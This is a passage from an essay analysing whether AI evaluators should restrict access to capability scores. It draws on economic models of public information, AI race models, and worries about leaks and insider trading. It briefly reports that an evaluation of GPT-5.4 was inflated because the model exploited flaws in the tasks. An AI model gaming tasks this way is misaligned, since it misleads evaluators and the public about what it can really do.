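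In the first section's example, halving the audience cut the loop strength k from 0.3 to 0.15. If reactions are proportional to the average weight, k falls further here, to about 0.13, because the people who still see the score also rely on it less. The score then settles at 61.5 instead of 64.3.

But investors who react less are not necessarily better informed. The table shows the average squared error of their judgements, calculated from Cornand and Heinemann's formulas.

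| Who sees the score | Average weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Half of the investors | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Nobody | 0 | 1.00 |

Here it is best to tell everyone, even though everyone then overreacts. In general, the share that minimizes the error is

(α + β)/(3rβ),

or everyone if this comes to more than 1. If r is 0.9, the best share is 74 percent, and restricting the audience to that share lowers the error from 0.83 to 0.72. Restriction never helps if r is below a third, or if the public score is at least twice as precise as a private trial.

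Sharing a score with fewer readers therefore makes investors' judgements more accurate only if investors care a lot about one another's opinions and already know a fair amount themselves. An evaluator that restricts a score to weaken the loop may leave investors with worse judgements.

### What people did in the laboratory

*Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2010) reports an experiment with 288 people, in which pairs of players tried to choose numbers close both to a hidden number and to each other's choice. Each player got two equally precise clues, one shared with their partner and one private. With r = 0.5, players should have given the shared clue a weight of 0.67, but on average they gave it between 0.52 and 0.59, depending on the session and the stage of the game. They seem to have thought only a step or two ahead about what their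 partners would do. The paper shows that if people reason this way, more precise public information always helps in Morris and Shin's model.

*Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2012) tested a smaller audience directly, with groups of seven players and r = 0.85. In the groups where the two clues were equally precise, players gave the shared clue an average weight of 0.68 when all seven saw it. When only five saw it, the average across all seven fell to 0.48, about as much as the theory predicted for a smaller audience. But the five who saw it still gave it an average weight of 0.67, so almost all of the drop came from the two who didn't. If investors behaved like this, halving the audience would only halve the reaction, which would bring k back to 0.15.

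The uninformed players lost 75 points per round on average, while the informed players gained 270. Baeriswyl and Cornand think a central bank might find such unfairness politically untenable, and that the press would soon report anything important anyway. They would rather the bank tell everyone something slightly ambiguous. In their experiment, giving each player a slightly different version of the shared clue lowered its average weight to 0.50. METR's verbal ratings, such as "borderline above the bar", may have a similar effect, since readers will interpret the words differently.

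A later experiment, *Public information and the concern for coordination* (Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira, 2020), found that public information had less influence when private information was very precise. Customers who test models thoroughly on their own work may therefore be less likely to overreact to a published score.

Some evidence also comes from real lending. Cornand and Heinemann cite research by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini on companies that borrow from several lenders. When information about a borrower became public, defaults rose and the company's debt fell permanently. Each lender presumably had to consider how the others would respond to the same news, as in Manso's model of credit ratings.

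### The case for telling everyone

Many readers took Morris and Shin's paper as an argument against openness. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the same model usually favours it. Making the public number more precise does harm only if

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r),

and the right-hand side is never more than 1/8. The public number's typical error would have to be at least 2.8 times that of a private estimate. Svensson considers this very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any private investor does. He also shows that if the two sources are equally precise, publishing is always better than saying nothing.

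This reply only partly applies to AI. An institute that spends months building a test probably measures general ability better than an investor who tries a few prompts. But an insurer that has run a model on its own claims for a month may know much more than the institute about the model's value to its business.

Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, accept that the size of the effect is the open question. In their reply to Svensson, they show that publishing a number can do harm even when it is more precise than private information, if the two share some errors. Customers' own tests of an AI model might share errors with its published score if they used well-known sample problems that were also in the model's training data. Svensson answers that in Morris and colleagues' example, publishing still helps under the most sensible assumption about the shared error. But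 James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, find a considerably stronger case against openness when the central bank can also act on the economy directly.

The value of public information also depends on whether coordination benefits the group as a whole. In Morris and Shin's model, one investor's gain from matching the others is another's loss. Other economists have studied markets where everyone benefits from coordination, and found that more precise public information always helps. Software companies that build tools for the same AI model may all benefit from coordination too.

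The theory gives little reason to restrict an accurate score. The case for restricting a very uncertain score is stronger, such as an Arena score based on a few hundred votes or METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Even then, an evaluator could wait for more data instead of limiting who sees the score.

### Would rivals be safer not knowing?

Competing developers also read the scores. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, where each can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The danger grows as teams learn more about each other, a result the abstract calls surprising. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

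Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dispute this conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They compare races in which capabilities are unknown, known only privately, or public. In a summary of the paper, they reject the older model's assumptions that the more capable team always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

Their main addition is "decisiveness", or how reliably the more capable team wins. Suppose each team's chance of winning is proportional to its capability raised to the power d, where d measures decisiveness. Two teams with a capability of 50 each have an even chance. If one cuts corners and reaches 55, its chance rises to 52 percent when d is 1 and to 87 percent when d is 20. Many teams might risk a disaster to gain 37 percentage points, but few would do so to gain two.

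In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a race with low decisiveness is safe whatever the teams know. As decisiveness rises, private information is the most dangerous at first, because a team may wrongly believe it is behind and take risks. Public information becomes the most dangerous only when the race is highly decisive. Teams compete less if they discover they are far apart, but may race harder if they discover they are close.

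The release of Kimi K3 suggests that leads in ordinary AI products are not very decisive, since Anthropic launched a higher-scoring model within days. Leads might become much more decisive if AI systems could improve themselves so quickly that nobody could catch the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI companies regularly publish their capabilities and still invest in safety, contrary to the older model. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how much the companies would have invested if they had published less, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any one model.

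Rivals can buy access to a model that is on sale and test it themselves, so keeping scores confidential could make a difference mainly for unreleased models.

### What evaluators keep back now

AI evaluators already withhold a lot of information, but mostly about their tests. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators be open by default and explain what a test is for, how it works, which version of the system they tested, how uncertain the result is, and whether they have a conflict of interest. It recommends withholding dangerous material, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and a large part of any test set that developers might train on.

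Under the guidance, the public gets enough to understand the result, developers get details of the weaknesses they need to fix, and trusted bodies such as governments can get more sensitive material under controls. The last arrangement resembles opt-in by the reader, but it applies to details like attack methods and dangerous test questions. ISED Canada does not suggest withholding ordinary scores from the public.

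It also recommends publishing a margin of error with almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 percent interval runs from 74 to 89 percent. Publishing the margin should stop readers from making too much of a four-point lead. It would not remove the extra weight that investors give the public number in Morris and Shin's model, because those investors already know how imprecise the number is.

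OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes similar recommendations and adds that reports should state how many attempts and how much computing power the model had. It also gives an example of how a number reported alone can mislead. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours.

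OpenAI makes its recommendations "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" but doesn't say who would judge those concerns. Evaluators often depend on developers for private information. Since GPT-5, for example, OpenAI has given METR and the safety lab Apollo Research access to its models' written reasoning for some evaluations. METR has published an account of how it protects confidential information, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

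A developer that shares such material will want some say over what the evaluator publishes. When Anthropic cut evidence from METR's assessment of its research in October 2026, METR could still publish its main conclusions. If the developer also had to approve the conclusions, publication would in effect be opt-in for the developer, even if the evaluator described the arrangement as a security measure.

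Delaying a score can work much like a veto, because a score matters most around a model's launch. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after it finished testing, and OpenAI launched the model in between. Nothing suggests that OpenAI caused the delay, but only insiders could have known the results before AISI published them. An agreement between an evaluator and a developer could set a short period for security checks, after which the evaluator may publish without the developer's approval.

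### A restricted finding that became news

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause.

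The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

The restrictions may well have kept the technical details from attackers, but the public still learned that AI had made important discoveries in cryptography. That may be the most valuable part for an investor, and the news came without a score or a margin of error. The comparison with ratings is loose because these were research findings, not test results. But a restricted score could become news in the same way, and people would hear that a model did alarmingly well without being able to check how well.

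### Leaks and insiders

The chance of a leak grows quickly with the number of readers. If 50 subscribers each have a 2 percent chance of leaking a score, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64.

Cornand and Heinemann are less worried about leaks. In the 2006 version of their paper, they point out that an informed trader usually loses an advantage by sharing what the central bank said. A trader who would gain from sharing the message also has a reason to distort it, so others should trust the trader's account less than an official announcement.

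Leaks of AI scores may be more common, because some readers gain directly from publicity. Developers want people to hear about their own good results and their rivals' bad ones. An investor who already owns shares in a developer benefits if others learn of its high score. The leaked scores will probably not be a fair sample, and people who haven't seen the full report can't easily tell which ones to believe.

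Subscribers can also profit without leaking anything. Someone who knew about Kimi K3 and its score in advance could have bet against Zhipu before its shares fell, and prediction markets on rankings offer similar opportunities. The evaluator can ban such trades in its terms, but it can't see its subscribers' trading accounts. It could reduce the problem by giving every subscriber the score at the same time, after the stock market closes. Subscribers would still know more than everyone else the next morning.

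Cornand and Heinemann expect insiders to prefer an audience even smaller than the one that is best for society, and suggest that banks with close ties to a central bank might lobby for this. An evaluator that sells access to its scores would also have an incentive to keep its audience small, because subscribers pay more for information that few others have. But subscriptions may become hard to sell once readers can easily share the scores, as the credit rating agencies seem to have found.

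### What the public would see instead

Even if an outside evaluator's score is restricted, the developer can still publish its own. Suppose the evaluator gives a model 60, but the developer tries several set-ups and announces a 70. If the evaluator's subscribers must keep the 60 to themselves, the public sees only the 70. With k at 0.3, those ten extra points add three points to the next score. A restriction meant to weaken the loop would then strengthen it, because the public would lose the score it could have used to correct the developer's claim.

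The evaluator could guard against this by telling developers in advance that it may publish its own result whenever they advertise a score on the same test. This rule would work less well if a developer advertised a score on a slightly different test. A developer with a good score might also announce it just to get the evaluator to publish a confirming result.

The public also loses a way to judge the risks. Christiano argued for publishing largely because it informs people outside the AI companies. A legislator could subscribe, but would have to agree to keep the scores confidential, and so could not quote them in a debate or show them to voters.

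An evaluator could give regulators the full results immediately and publish only a summary, such as the number of models above a danger threshold. The public would learn how fast AI was advancing without seeing which company was ahead. This works only if there are enough models to hide the individual results. If people know that three companies have new models and the summary lists three above the threshold, they can tell that each company's model is above it.

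### Which parts of the loop would weaken

The investment route weakens only if investors don't see the score. Large investors can afford a subscription and would gain the most from it, so they would probably sign up first. If investors with 80 percent of the money subscribed and reacted as before, this part of k would fall by only a fifth. An evaluator could exclude investors, but they might still learn the score from the developer while negotiating a deal.

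Revenue from customers works in a similar way. A small business that can't see the score may choose a model by price or reputation, while a large company subscribes or runs its own trial. Feedback from customers would fall, but small businesses might choose worse models.

A developer that learned its score, or ran a copy of the test itself, could keep training for the test as before. Withholding the score from the developer would help only if the test were hidden and the developer could not imitate it closely. The developer would also lose information about real weaknesses, which could reduce real improvement as well as test-specific gains.

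If the terms forbid anyone from advertising the restricted score, developers gain less from publishing selectively, but they can still advertise their best results on other tests.

A restricted audience would have one advantage for research. If more investors applied than the evaluator had places for, it could choose among them by lottery and then compare how much the winners and losers invested in each developer. Because the two groups would differ only by chance, a consistent difference in investment would show how investors react to a score, which is the step in k that studies of share prices have not been able to isolate.
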